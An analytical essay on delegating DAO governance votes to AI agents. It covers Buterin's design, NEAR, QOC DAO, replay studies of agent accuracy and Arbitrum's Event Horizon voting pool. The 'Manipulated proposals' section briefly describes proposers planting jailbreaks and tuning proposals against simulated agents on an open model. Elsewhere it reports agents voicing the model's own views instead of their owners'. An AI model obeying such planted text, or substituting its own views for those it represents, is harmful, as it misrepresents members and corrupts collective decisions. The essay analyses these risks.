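An agent that can predict someone's votes has to know a lot about them. Public votes also expose people to pressure. In January 2026, Buterin wrote that "without privacy, governance becomes a social game" (The Block, *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*). His plan therefore protects both the voter's identity and the information the agent uses.

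A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A member could prove that she was eligible to vote without showing which address was hers or how she voted. Rodrigues says this would reduce problems including coercion, bribery and the copying of large holders' votes. Bribery would still be possible if voters could prove to a buyer how they had voted. If votes are weighted by tokens, the system would also need to hide the weights, because a vote with 12.8 million tokens behind it is easy to trace to its owner.

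Multi-party computation lets several computers calculate a joint result without sharing their data with each other. The data stays private unless too many of the computers' operators collude. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that keeps a program's data hidden even from the machine's owner. It is usually faster than multi-party computation, but users have to trust the chip's maker, and a flaw could expose their data.

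Buterin would use these tools for decisions that involve secrets, such as job applications and legal disputes. Members' agents would examine the confidential material inside the protected system and release only their judgements. This could give members a say in matters that a DAO now has to leave to a few trusted people. But a member could not read the material herself, so she could not tell whether her agent had judged a job applicant sensibly. Her control would depend almost entirely on the instructions she gave beforehand.

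The tools also don't stop a company that runs the agent's model on an ordinary server from reading what the agent sends it. Running the model at home avoids this, but the hardware is expensive. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin suggests that people who can't afford a powerful enough laptop should buy a machine with friends and connect to it remotely. They would then have to trust whoever looked after the machine.

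### NEAR's planned delegates

The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, has set out a schedule for building AI delegates. Its early plans were much more ambitious than Buterin's. In the conference talk *H-AI-L to the Chief*, Rettig (2025) announced work on an "AI President" that would govern NEAR so that people could focus on other things.

The foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* is more gradual, with three overlapping phases. In the "support" phase, due in the last quarter of 2025, a dashboard would help people assess proposals. A Delegate Agent would "represent" them from the first quarter of 2026, and a Manager Agent would "organize" their decisions from the second. Members would still vote for themselves when using the dashboard, but their control over a Delegate Agent would depend on how easily they could instruct it, correct it and take back their votes. A Manager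 Agent's power could be less visible if it influenced which questions reached members and when, because members cannot correct votes on proposals they have not seen.

The schedule seems to have slipped or changed. The roadmap covered only the foundation's own product team, and House of Stake was due to get a separate plan. In spring 2026, House of Stake said it had "no predefined playbook" and would work in "seasons" of experiments while it became an independent institution. House of Stake's *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership* describes its "verifiable AI delegates" as still in development. House of Stake has been passing proposals, including the one on the developer rebate, but it is unclear whether the Delegate Agent has cast a binding vote.

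### QOC DAO and the removal of human review

*QOC DAO* proposes a different route to automated voting, named after its method of dividing a decision into a question, options and criteria. The DAO gives each criterion j a weight wⱼ. Evaluators then score from 0 to 100 how well each option k meets each criterion, and the option with the highest total wins:

S(k) = Σⱼ wⱼ e(k, j),

where e(k, j) is the average score.

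Suppose the criteria are financial return, weighted 60, and security, weighted 40. Funding a project scores 80 on return and 20 on security, for a total of 5,600. Refusing it scores 40 and 70, for a total of 5,200, so the project gets the money. If both weights were 50, refusal would win by 5,500 to 5,000. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide close cases before anyone has made a proposal.

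In the first step of the plan, members do the scoring. In the second, AI agents simulate groups with an interest in the proposal, such as users or experts, and members accept or reject the agents' recommendation. In the third, the agents' result becomes the DAO's decision, and nobody reviews or approves it.

The paper calls this last step "unbiased", which is hard to accept because someone writes the description of each group, or the agents learn it from past proposals that may have neglected some members. The agents represent groups, not individuals, so a member has no agent of her own to correct or dismiss. She receives a report on the scores only after the decision.

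The first step also has a filter against manipulation, which can discard scores far from the average. If only one member had noticed a security flaw, that member's score would look like manipulation and could be discarded. If a DAO applied the filter to scores from a mixture of people and similar agents, the agents' scores could set the average, and the scores of people who disagreed could be discarded.

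| Design | Whose views the agent represents | Who makes the final choice | What a member still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's personal agent | One owner | The agent, unless it asks | Instructions, answers, corrections and revocation |
| NEAR's dashboard | Nobody's | The member | Her vote |
| NEAR's Delegate Agent | The people it votes for | The agent | Depends on the finished design |
| QOC DAO, second step | Groups with an interest | The members | Whether to follow the recommendation |
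| QOC DAO, third step | Groups with an interest | The agents | Criteria and weights, if the DAO's rules allow |

### Higher turnout and its side effects

Buterin's design gives members more control than the other designs that vote automatically, but it does not give them more tokens. It can still reduce the influence of large delegates by raising turnout. At Uniswap, a delegate with 12.5 million UNI would have cast 10% of the votes on UNIfication, but only 2% if the holders of all 629 million tokens outside the treasury had voted.

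Higher turnout would also make a quorum less useful. A quorum now gives some assurance that enough people cared about a proposal to vote on it. If holders of only 6.4% of Uniswap's tokens outside the treasury had agents that always voted, those agents could meet the quorum of 40 million UNI by themselves. A harmful proposal that nobody noticed could then pass, when previously it would have failed to reach the quorum. DAOs that allow voting agents may therefore need a separate minimum for votes that people cast themselves.

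### When the agent should ask

Asking is the owner's main chance to influence a particular vote, so a lot depends on when the agent does it. Let p be the probability that the agent's intended vote is the one its owner would choose. Let L be the cost of a wrong vote and c the cost of the owner's attention. If the owner always knows the right answer, the agent should ask when

(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose answering a question takes the owner ten minutes, which they value at $5. If a wrong vote would cost $100, the agent should ask whenever p is below 0.95. If a wrong vote would cost $20, it should ask only when p is below 0.75. If a wrong vote would cost less than $10, it should never ask, because on a yes-or-no question it can always choose the side with a p of at least 0.5.

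Under this rule, the agent may ask when it would not under Buterin's, because his rule requires it to be unsure and to consider the issue important. If a wrong vote would cost $1,000, the agent following this formula would ask even when it is 99% sure.

L is difficult to set. Suppose the wrong outcome would cost a small holder $2,000, but the chance that her vote decides the result is one in 100,000. A wrong vote has an expected cost to her of two cents, so an agent that counted only this cost would never ask her anything. It would ask large holders, whose votes are more likely to decide the result. An agent meant to give small holders influence should therefore judge a vote's importance by what the whole DAO stands to lose.

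The rule also depends on the agent's own estimate of p. Suppose an agent estimates p at 0.99 for a group of votes but gets only 60% of them right. With L at $100, it calculates an expected loss of $1 per vote and doesn't ask the owner, although the real expected loss is $40. The agent could overestimate p because the owner has changed her mind since she last wrote about the subject, or because she never wrote about it and the model defaulted to the usual opinion.

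The agent could partly remedy this by asking its owner about some votes at random, however confident it is. If it casts 200 votes a year and asks about ten of them, and 20% of its confident votes are wrong, the owner has an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake. She should answer before she sees the agent's choice, since people tend to accept a machine's suggestion. Answering ten questions would take her less than two hours a year.

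### How much information many agents add

Small mistakes matter less when agents misjudge their owners independently, because wrong yes votes and wrong no votes can cancel out. But agents built on the same model may all misread a proposal in the same way.

Suppose there are n agents with equally variable errors, and that the average correlation between two agents' errors is r. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single agent. Independent agents would achieve the same variance with a group of only

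n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At r = 0.3, 200 agents provide as much information as about 3.3 independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/r.

| Average correlation r | 20 agents | 200 agents | 2,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 66.9 | 95.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

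Unequal voting power reduces these numbers further. In Tchuente's data, three voters cast an average of 69.5% of the votes. With that share, the result is at most as informative as a vote among 6.2 independent voters with equal power, even if nobody's errors are correlated. If r is 0.3, that maximum falls to 2.4.

The formula concerns errors rather than votes. If 200 members all oppose a proposal and their agents all vote against it, the votes are highly correlated but no agent has made a mistake. A personal agent makes one judgement about the proposal and another about its owner. Errors about owners should be fairly independent because each agent reads a different person's history, but errors about the proposal are more likely to be shared because all the agents read the same text.

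Using models from different companies may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% is a rate of agreement, not a correlation coefficient (r), and the models were not predicting anyone's votes. On a yes-or-no proposal, two agents that are both wrong always agree, so a DAO would need to measure how often agents are wrong together.

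Shared errors also weaken the rule that an agent should ask its owner when it is unsure. If one misleading sentence makes a thousand agents confident, none of them asks, and no member has a reason to warn the others.

### Manipulated proposals and the choice of model

People who want money from a DAO have an incentive to write jailbreaks, text designed to make a model ignore its instructions. Buterin raised this objection five months before his proposal, writing that if an AI allocates funding, "people WILL put a jailbreak" in their requests. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* reports that he preferred a system with human jurors. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025) reports that he was objecting specifically to "naive" AI governance.

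The two positions are compatible, because a single AI in charge of the money is an easier target than thousands of agents with different private instructions. But the difference in difficulty is smaller if most agents use the same model. An attacker could download an open model, invent typical members and rewrite a proposal until most simulated agents supported it. Keeping members' instructions private would make this harder, since the attacker couldn't copy them.

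Buterin also suggests prediction markets to filter out bad proposals. Agents would bet on whether the DAO would accept a proposal and earn money if they were right. This should work against obvious spam, but it would work less well against a proposal written to fool voting agents, because bets on its acceptance would pay out if the agents were fooled into passing it.

Dependence on a supplier is a separate danger, because a company that changes its model can change thousands of votes without any attack. *QOC DAO* reports tests in which one OpenAI model approved 76 of 102 past proposals and a newer one approved 27, using the same voting method. An owner can avoid such sudden changes by running a fixed version of an open model at home, but she then has to maintain it herself. If friends share her machine, their agents will probably make the same errors.

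### Debate and members' own opinions

A vote normally comes after a discussion in which people can change their minds. An agent that infers its owner's view from old messages may vote as she would have before hearing the arguments. Buterin's proposal addresses this with agents that take part in public discussion. They would put a person's views into a form she could share without exposing private details, summarise what people agree on, and let each participant respond. The Block notes that he had already called for forums and other means of communication to be part of DAO governance. The plan is sensible, but agents could end up discussing a proposal with one another while their owners ignored the result.

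BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* proposes a system in which people still cast the votes. Members would vote in secret, and AI agents could only read information. But each member would make seven decisions a day, taking up to two hours, without talking to anyone else. Buterin observed in January that people who have to decide something every week lose interest after the first month, so few would probably keep this up. Having members decide alone would also remove the discussion that voting agents threaten. BeTrueCore has no prototype and cites disputed experiments with random number generators as an inspiration.

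The more lasting worry is that owners may stop forming opinions. A member who no longer reads proposals gives her agent nothing new to learn from, and when it asks her something, she may base her answer on its summary. Its predictions might then become more accurate only because she had started to agree with it. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the risks of relying too much on automated systems and the value of thinking for oneself. Buterin's January post proposed using AI on a limited scale, to support human judgement.

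Most token holders don't vote now, so they would lose little by using an agent. The danger is that the active minority, such as the member who raised the alarm at Indexed Finance, might also leave the reading of proposals to agents. A DAO could then gain thousands of votes but lose the few people who would have noticed a malicious proposal.

### A cap on agents' votes

One proposed safeguard is a limit on the share of voting power that AI agents may use. According to a 2026 survey, no DAO enforces such a limit.

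A cap could work by reducing the weight of every agent's vote. Suppose that agents cast 60% of the votes, people cast 40%, and agents may supply no more than 20% of the final count. The DAO could then count only ten agent votes for every 40 from people, giving each agent's vote a sixth of its normal weight. This would limit the damage from a shared error. It would also reduce the voting power of members who used agents, many of them the small holders whom Buterin wants to help, and give more influence to large delegates who voted themselves.

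Enforcement is a bigger problem. A vote from a program looks the same on a blockchain as a vote from a person, and an owner could copy her agent's choice by hand. Zero-knowledge proofs would make agents even harder to identify. Requiring voters to prove that they are human would not show that they made the decision themselves.

A limit on each model's share would deal with shared errors more directly, without penalising everyone who used an agent. But a DAO would have to know which model each agent ran. Trusted hardware could certify this for agents that declared themselves, but members could avoid the limit by not declaring theirs.

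## Tests of whether AI agents vote as people would

A member who is thinking of letting an agent vote for her will want to know how often it would vote as she does. Researchers can test this by showing an agent old proposals and comparing its choices with how people voted. Doing so puts no money at risk, and the DAO already has the voting records.

### The DAO-AI replay

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first replays of DAO votes, using 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, including Uniswap, Aave and Arbitrum. Just over half of the proposals came from Balancer and Aura Finance. The most common type concerned technical settings, such as how much people may borrow against a token.

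The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each proposal, it received the text and options from Snapshot, the forum discussion with a score for its tone, a record of how the votes had built up, and data on how prices and deposits had moved around the time of similar proposals. It had to choose one option and justify the choice. Its instructions were to maximise the organisation's long-term growth and to use the votes so far only "as a data point".

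The agent's choice matched the final outcome on 92.5% of the proposals. Human voters with at least five recorded votes chose the winning option 76.6% of the time on average. Capponi and colleagues conclude that such an agent could stand in for the average voter.

The agent's percentage is an average over proposals, while the human percentage is an average over voters, so someone who voted five times counts as much as someone who voted 500 times. If occasional voters turn out mainly for contested proposals, they will be on the losing side more often, whatever their judgement. A breakdown by type of proposal allows a fairer comparison.

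| Type of proposal | Number | Humans agreed with outcome | Agent agreed with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

The human average is about 88% when weighted by the number of proposals, so the agent's lead shrinks from 16 points to about four. The agent did worse than people only in the last row, where the gap is fewer than five proposals.

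Capponi and colleagues report an average alignment of 0.912 for the agent and 0.908 for the humans on a measure that weights votes by tokens. This small lead is doubtful because their results also give 0.908 as the agent's score when every voter counts equally, so one of the two labels may be a mistake.

### Easy votes and hard ones

Most outcomes were lopsided, with the winning option receiving 94% of the voting power on average and a median of 99%. A program that approved everything might therefore have done well, but Capponi and colleagues do not report that baseline.

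The paper's data allow only a guess at how well approving every proposal would have done. A note under the breakdown defines "change" as a proposal that called for one, but a caption elsewhere labels the same split "decision direction". If the split records whether the DAO adopted the change, approving everything would have matched 86.5% of the two-option votes, compared with 94.3% for the agent, so the agent would have shown some skill. Otherwise, there is no way to tell whether it did.

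Capponi and colleagues also ran the agent as if voting had just opened, without the discussion or the tallies. It still matched 91.7% of outcomes. When given the later information, it changed its choice on 134 proposals and matched about 26 more outcomes overall. The agent therefore did more than copy the leading option, but the result also suggests that most outcomes were predictable before anyone had debated them. The model may have read about some of them during training.

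The 156 contested proposals, on which the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power, are a harder test. The agent matched the outcome on 54.2% of them (95% interval about 46% to 62%), compared with about 94% of the remaining proposals. Capponi and colleagues write that the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters under stricter conditions, but they report no comparable figure for human voters on the contested proposals.

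The set of 156 proposals is also odd because the winning option had only 37.4% of the voting power on average, although 118 of the proposals were two-option votes, in which a winner normally has at least half. Heavy abstention, proposals that failed for lack of a quorum, or mistakes in recording the outcome could explain this. Some of the "contested" proposals may not have been close.

In a result that could interest small holders, the agent agreed with 66.8% of individual voters but with only 45.3% of the voting power. It therefore sided with the broader group of voters more often than with the largest holders, although nobody had instructed it to.

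### What the price data show

Capponi and colleagues also tried to test whether the agent's choices were good for the DAO by checking whether the token's price rose around the time of the decision. For two-option proposals that called for a change, the price rose after 45.9% of the decisions the agent endorsed and 45.7% of those the DAO adopted. They take this similarity as evidence that the agent's reasoning is economically valid.

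But the agent had endorsed 99.1% of those outcomes, so the two figures cover nearly the same decisions and would have been almost equal whether those decisions were wise or foolish. An agent that tossed a coin would also pass this test, because it would endorse a random half of the adopted decisions, and prices would rise after those about as often as after all of them.

The informative cases are the roughly 255 proposals on which the agent and the DAO disagreed. The DAO didn't carry out the agent's choice on any of them, so there is no price data on what would have happened if it had.

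### Matching a result and representing a member

A larger problem is that the test does not measure how well an agent represents a particular member. The agent had no information about any member's holdings, opinions or past votes. An agent can agree with the majority almost every time and still poorly represent a member who often disagrees with the majority.

Suppose a member votes with the outcome on a share m of two-option proposals, and an agent does so on a share s. If their departures from the outcome are unrelated, the agent votes as she does with probability

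sm + (1 − s)(1 − m).

With the DAO-AI figures, s = 0.925 and m = 0.766, the agent would match her vote 73% of the time, which is fairly high for an agent with no information about her. But it would vote with her on only 7.5% of the proposals where she opposed the result and was trying to change it. Even if every vote the agent cast against the result coincided with one of hers, it would match only 32% of her dissenting votes.

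*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) distinguishes predicting how someone will vote from advising how they should vote, given their policy preferences and priorities. A member who usually follows a well-known delegate may vote against her own stated priorities, so an accurate prediction of her vote would be bad advice. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) gave a model written profiles of voters and two kinds of instruction, and includes a case in which changing the instruction changed the vote for the same profile. Capponi and colleagues gave the instruction to maximise growth, but a personal agent should leave the choice of goal to its owner, who may prefer a DAO that grows more slowly and takes fewer risks.

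### Comparing an agent with its own voter

Studies that check a model against individual people come mostly from ordinary politics. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo published an early one in 2024, which is now a chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained language models on data from half the volunteers and tested them on the rest. The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7% of the choices, and several others predicted about 70%.

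The researchers compared the models with a rule that predicts voters will always choose the policies of the candidate who shares their political orientation. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's policies, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models could also predict choices between two policies of the same candidate, which the rule cannot do.

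The researchers gave these models only details such as age, education and political orientation about each test volunteer, so the models were predicting what a person of that description would choose. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) quotes Bullock and colleagues' verdict that the work "stops far short" of a real digital twin. The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. A random 5% sample of volunteers could explain about 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity, and adding a model's predictions raised this to about 75%.

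Yang and colleagues ran an experiment on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Their paper, *LLM Voting* (2024), reports that models differed from people in how many projects they approved and how much self-interest their votes showed, and that the models' choices lacked diversity. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, note that this was a lab experiment with 180 students. Their own study compared models with ballots and survey responses from actual voters.

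Six language models received the traits of individual voters and voted in their place. In two-candidate US presidential elections, they matched the individual's choice 84.5% of the time on average. In a vote on city projects in Aarau, Switzerland, where people could spread points over many options, similarity to individual ballots fell to 5.7%. The combined results were much closer to those of the human voters, because many individual errors cancelled out. A conventional machine-learning model did slightly better than the language models. AI agents may also misrepresent individual members in DAOs that ask them to divide a grants budget among dozens of applicants.

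Majumdar and colleagues also found that agents did more to restore the collective result when they replaced people likely to abstain than when they replaced people at random. This seems promising for DAOs, where most holders abstain, but the people classed as likely to abstain had in fact voted, so the researchers could compare the agents' choices with their votes. That comparison isn't possible for people who have never voted.

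### Learning from choices or instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) comes closer to testing a personal agent, because each agent learned from the person it acted for, although the task was gambling rather than voting. In the experiment, where real money depended on the answers, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an agent. They later made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that these would be used to grade the agents.

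An agent that saw a person's earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of their new choices, and an agent that saw only the written instructions predicted 71%. With no personal information, the model was right 65% of the time, so personal information added at most nine percentage points. A standard economic model of risk-taking was right 75% of the time.

Two well-chosen earlier choices worked as well as the written instructions. A DAO could therefore ask each new owner to vote on a few difficult old proposals before her agent starts work. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes similar agents for company shareholders, supports this approach by citing research by Small and colleagues, in which models given someone's earlier votes accurately predicted that person's votes on new statements. The models' confidence was also a good guide to their accuracy, which is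 as important as accuracy itself for an agent that must decide when to ask its owner.

When a person's instructions conflicted with their past choices, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only 49%. A member could therefore change how her agent votes by switching to another company's model, without changing anything she has told the agent.

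Participants were also poor at judging which of the two agents was more accurate. When the agents differed in accuracy, 56% chose the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than guessing. People may not judge any better if they build the agent themselves, because taking part in the design may lead them to trust it too much, according to *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026). An owner's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent votes as the owner would.

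### Errors that fall on particular groups

An agent can be accurate on average and still be consistently biased against some of the people it represents. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model the profiles of 10,912 Americans who had voted in 2012, 2016 or 2020. In the 2020 data, both models correctly predicted about 85% of individual votes, and Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was only about three points off.

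However, Claude underestimated the Democratic share in 2020 by 10.6 points among men and by 10.8 points among people with no more than a high school education. It predicted a gap between men and women about three times as large as the real one. It overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by 13.5 points, though that estimate rests on only 89 people. In the Brazilian study, too, every model predicted liberals better than conservatives and graduates better than non-graduates.

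Asking Claude again did not help, because it gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Telling it to represent racial and ethnic groups fairly about doubled its largest racial error in 2020, from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Leaving out the voter's gender reduced its largest gender error by 42% and hardly changed accuracy, but leaving out race made the errors for racial groups worse.

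| Study | People | Choice | Agent's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudiño-Rosero | 267 Brazilians | One of two policies | 76.7% (best model) | 50% by chance |
| Majumdar and colleagues | US voters, three elections | One of two candidates | 84.5% | Conventional model slightly better |
| Qi and colleagues | 5,141 US voters, 2020 | One of two candidates | About 85% | Group errors above 10 points |
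| Ellis and Huang | 267 Americans | One of two lotteries | 71–74% | 65% with no personal information |

The two studies of US elections, done two years apart, used largely the same survey data, and the newer model was hardly more accurate. The comparison is rough because the voter profiles were not identical, but it suggests that the amount of information in the profiles limits accuracy, and that better models may not solve the problem.

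A DAO usually doesn't know its members' age or gender, but the same thing could happen with other labels. An agent told that its owner is a developer might vote according to a stereotype of developers, even if she cares more about the value of her tokens. If many agents did this, developers would appear more united than they are. The DAO would need to check the agents' accuracy separately for developers, traders, and small and large holders, because a good overall average would not reveal the error.

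### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the debate has already happened, whereas live agents would post in the forum, summarise arguments for their owners and perhaps persuade them, which would change the votes they were supposed to predict. Simulating the debate is not yet a good substitute for a real one. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from the records of people who took part in a 2017 poll in South Korea about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. Letting the agents debate did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

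Nobody tries to influence a replayed agent either. Proposers wrote the DAO-AI proposals to convince human voters and had no reason to include jailbreaks, so replaying those proposals does not show how an agent would cope with them. Gudiño-Rosero simulated jailbreak attacks on models that draft consensus statements, using opinions from a British deliberation experiment, to see how the attacker's rhetoric and the balance of opinion affected the attacks' success.

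The remaining difference could work in the agents' favour, because a live agent has an owner who can correct it. But evidence from a working platform is discouraging. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website where agents take part in discussions for their users. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them an action that may have misrepresented them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one.

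Low and colleagues found signs that agents tend to express the model's views when they don't consult their users. Opinions written without consultation were more alike than those that followed an interview with the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Similarity is only an indirect sign of error, and just 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison needs repeating. But the results suggest that asking a member about the current proposal may be more useful than storing pages of her old conversations.

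### A trial with real members

A better trial could begin without giving agents any votes. Members of several DAOs would set up agents but keep casting their own votes. Each agent would publish a hash of its choice before its owner voted, and the owner would not see the choice itself until voting closed.

The researchers would then compare the agents with simpler alternatives, such as approving everything or copying the delegate with the most voting power. They should also compare them with the human delegate each member would have picked, since the agent would replace that person. *Fairness in Token Delegation* compares holders with their delegates using past votes and the topics they discuss in forums, and researchers could use the same method here. Members should answer some questions again a few weeks later. If a member gives the same answer only 85% of the time, an agent that matches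 her 80% of the time is doing well.

Contested proposals would be slow to collect. They made up under 5% of the DAO-AI sample, so a DAO with seven proposals a quarter would have about one a year. Collecting 50 in a year would take about 39 such DAOs. Recruiting more members would not solve this, because even a thousand votes on one proposal would only show how agents handle that proposal. The researchers could report results for members' dissenting votes sooner, since those also occur on uncontested proposals.

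In a second stage, the agents would cast real votes with a small, fixed share of the voting power. Agents that post in a forum affect everyone who reads it, so the researchers would have to randomise whole DAOs or discussions rather than individual members. They could pay testers to write misleading but harmless proposals, and remind only some owners to check their agents. A short quiz on recent proposals would show whether owners had stopped reading them.

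*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) shows that part of this is feasible. In a preregistered experiment, each participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different AI safety topic. People changed their policy preferences after every process, but more after discussing the topic directly than after agents had deliberated for them. They also preferred agents that argued more assertively on their behalf. A DAO that chose its voting agents by popularity might therefore end up with the most forceful ones, even if others represented members more accurately.

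No DAO has reported a trial like this. The fullest record of voting agents in live use comes from Arbitrum, which delegated real votes to a pool of them.

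## Arbitrum's delegation to a pool of AI voting agents

Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum and makes transactions cheaper. Holders of its token, ARB, vote on its rules and treasury. In August 2024, a team called Event Horizon asked them to lend voting power to people who owned few tokens. Event Horizon argued in *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) that someone with $500 worth of ARB has little reason to vote, because such a small holding hardly affects the result. The token holders agreed, and in September they delegated 7 million ARB from the treasury to Event Horizon's voting pool for one year.

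Anyone who passed an identity check could claim a free Voter Pass, a non-transferable token that gave its holder one vote in the pool. The pool then cast all its ARB for whichever option won, so each vote carried more weight when fewer people took part. Event Horizon expected this extra weight to attract voters.

### The terms of the mandate

As a precaution, a committee of five was to hold the tokens in a multisig wallet, so the pool could vote with them but not spend them. Any three committee members could turn the pool's vote into an abstention. The delegation needed a new vote to continue after a year, and DAO members could end it sooner through a Snapshot poll. Event Horizon received 200,000 ARB and assigned 40,000 of it to twice-yearly reports on measures such as how many people voted. The committee shared another 125,000 ARB.

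The veto was weaker than it looks because three of the committee's five members had to object. If each member had an independent 50% chance of noticing a bad vote, the committee would stop half of bad votes, compared with 97% if one objection were enough. One of the five seats belonged to Event Horizon, and if that member never objected to the pool's votes, the committee would stop 31%.

### From people to agents

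In forum updates, Event Horizon (2024) reported only about 15 voters per proposal in October and 18 in December, by which time it had issued 610 passes. In the December update, the team also raised the idea of AI agents, suggesting that 500 bots voting as their owners wished might represent the community better than 20 people voting by hand.

Event Horizon made the switch to agents about five months into the term, soon after a sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. The attack occurred in a vote with about 30 voters, and the team suspected that the attacker was a troll among the DAO's own delegates. Event Horizon removed the voting button, so that people could vote only by telling an agent what to do. It also planned to track internet addresses, freeze suspicious agents and search users' conversations with their agents for signs that one person controlled several agents. The team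 admitted that this made the pool more centralised, but considered it justified because access was free and "not a right". Buterin's plan for personal agents, by contrast, tries to keep such conversations private.

In its half-way report, Event Horizon said that an average of 10 to 15 voters took part per proposal in the first six months, and about 150 after two weeks with agents. It explained that extra voting power had given people a reason to take part, but reading forums and proposals was still too much work. With an agent, owners only had to answer a few questions, which took under two minutes.

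One delegate called the change "simply unacceptable" without a new vote. He pointed out that Event Horizon had expected more than 2,600 voters with a meaningful say, and that many of the 16 or so who usually voted were already delegates. He thought the experiment had shown that ordinary holders weren't interested even when they could influence 7 million ARB. Event Horizon replied that it still aimed to increase participation, and that telling an agent to vote "yes" was no different from pressing a button.

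That is true of someone who gives the instruction. But the agents voted without instructions by default, and the DAO had never agreed to that.

### How the agents voted

Event Horizon's *Technical specifications* describes how the system works. When a user claims a pass, the platform creates a wallet for that user's agent, which gets one vote in the pool. When Arbitrum publishes a proposal, the platform copies it to the pool's own voting space and runs every agent. Each agent receives the proposal, related material such as the forum discussion, and a "personality" and "memory" specific to its owner. The memory is a list of sentences the owner has asked the agent to remember. The agent then chooses for, against or abstain and writes a reason. Event Horizon signs the vote with the key to the agent's wallet.

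The agents differ only in some text at the start of the prompt, which may come from a two-minute questionnaire. They share everything else, including the language model and the store of documents they search, so a change of model would affect every agent at once.

The pool's vote closes 24 hours before the DAO's. The platform then counts the result and submits it for the whole pool. After the sybil attack, Event Horizon said it would give the veto holders 22 of those hours, leaving two to submit the vote. The veto holders were by then the signers of Arbitrum's Multisig Support Service (MSS), which held wallets for several of the DAO's programmes.

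Owners could preview their agent's vote and, according to Event Horizon, override it at any time. One user wrote on the forum that every attempt to do so had failed, and asked for step-by-step instructions.

### What a majority of the pool controlled

The pool cast 212 votes on one proposal in spring 2025. With no abstentions, a majority of 107 would have been enough to direct all 7 million ARB. Event Horizon claimed that each of its voters represented about 43,000 ARB, as much as the 65th-largest voter in the DAO. But unlike a large holder's tokens, an agent's share can count towards the option it voted against. If the pool split 107 to 105, the losing agents' share, almost 3.5 million ARB, would go to the winning option.

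Goverland, a site that displays DAO votes, has records of many of the pool's internal results, and Event Horizon published others.

| Subject of the vote | Date | Votes cast | Share for the leading option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for late grants | November 2024 (before agents) | 18 | 78% |
| The pool's own delegation | May–June 2025 | 218 | 87% |
| Lowering Arbitrum's quorum | Mid-2025 | 219 | 91% |
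| Investing 8,500 ETH | September–October 2025 | 381 | 83% |
| Council election, six candidates | November–December 2025 | 385 | 39% |
| Moving idle funds | March 2026 | 2 | 100% |

The agents did not all vote the same way. Even on lowering the quorum, Event Horizon had 199 votes in favour and 20 against. The 18 votes from November 2024 in Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Restitution For Extensively Delayed ArbitrumDAO Minigrant Winners* (2024) were almost as one-sided as the agents' later votes. Most DAO votes are lopsided, so these figures can't show how far the agents' errors were correlated.

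Other evidence also suggests that the agents were too alike. In a summary of their reasons for supporting an events programme, Event Horizon grouped 78 votes under a single argument about community and sustainable growth. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, a later plan for more tools, lists "the lack of differentiation" as one of the greatest limitations of voting agents and says that changing the prompt makes only subtle differences. By the earlier formula for correlated votes, a few hundred such agents might provide little more information than a handful of independent ones.

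The winner-take-all rule mattered most in the council election, recorded in Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025). The leading candidate received 152 of 385 votes, so under that rule the pool's whole weight would have gone to someone most agents had not chosen. In its plan, Event Horizon proposed software that would let the pool split its weight in proportion to the agents' votes. This would have been fairer to the minority and limited the effect of a narrow win obtained with fake accounts.

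### A promise to abstain

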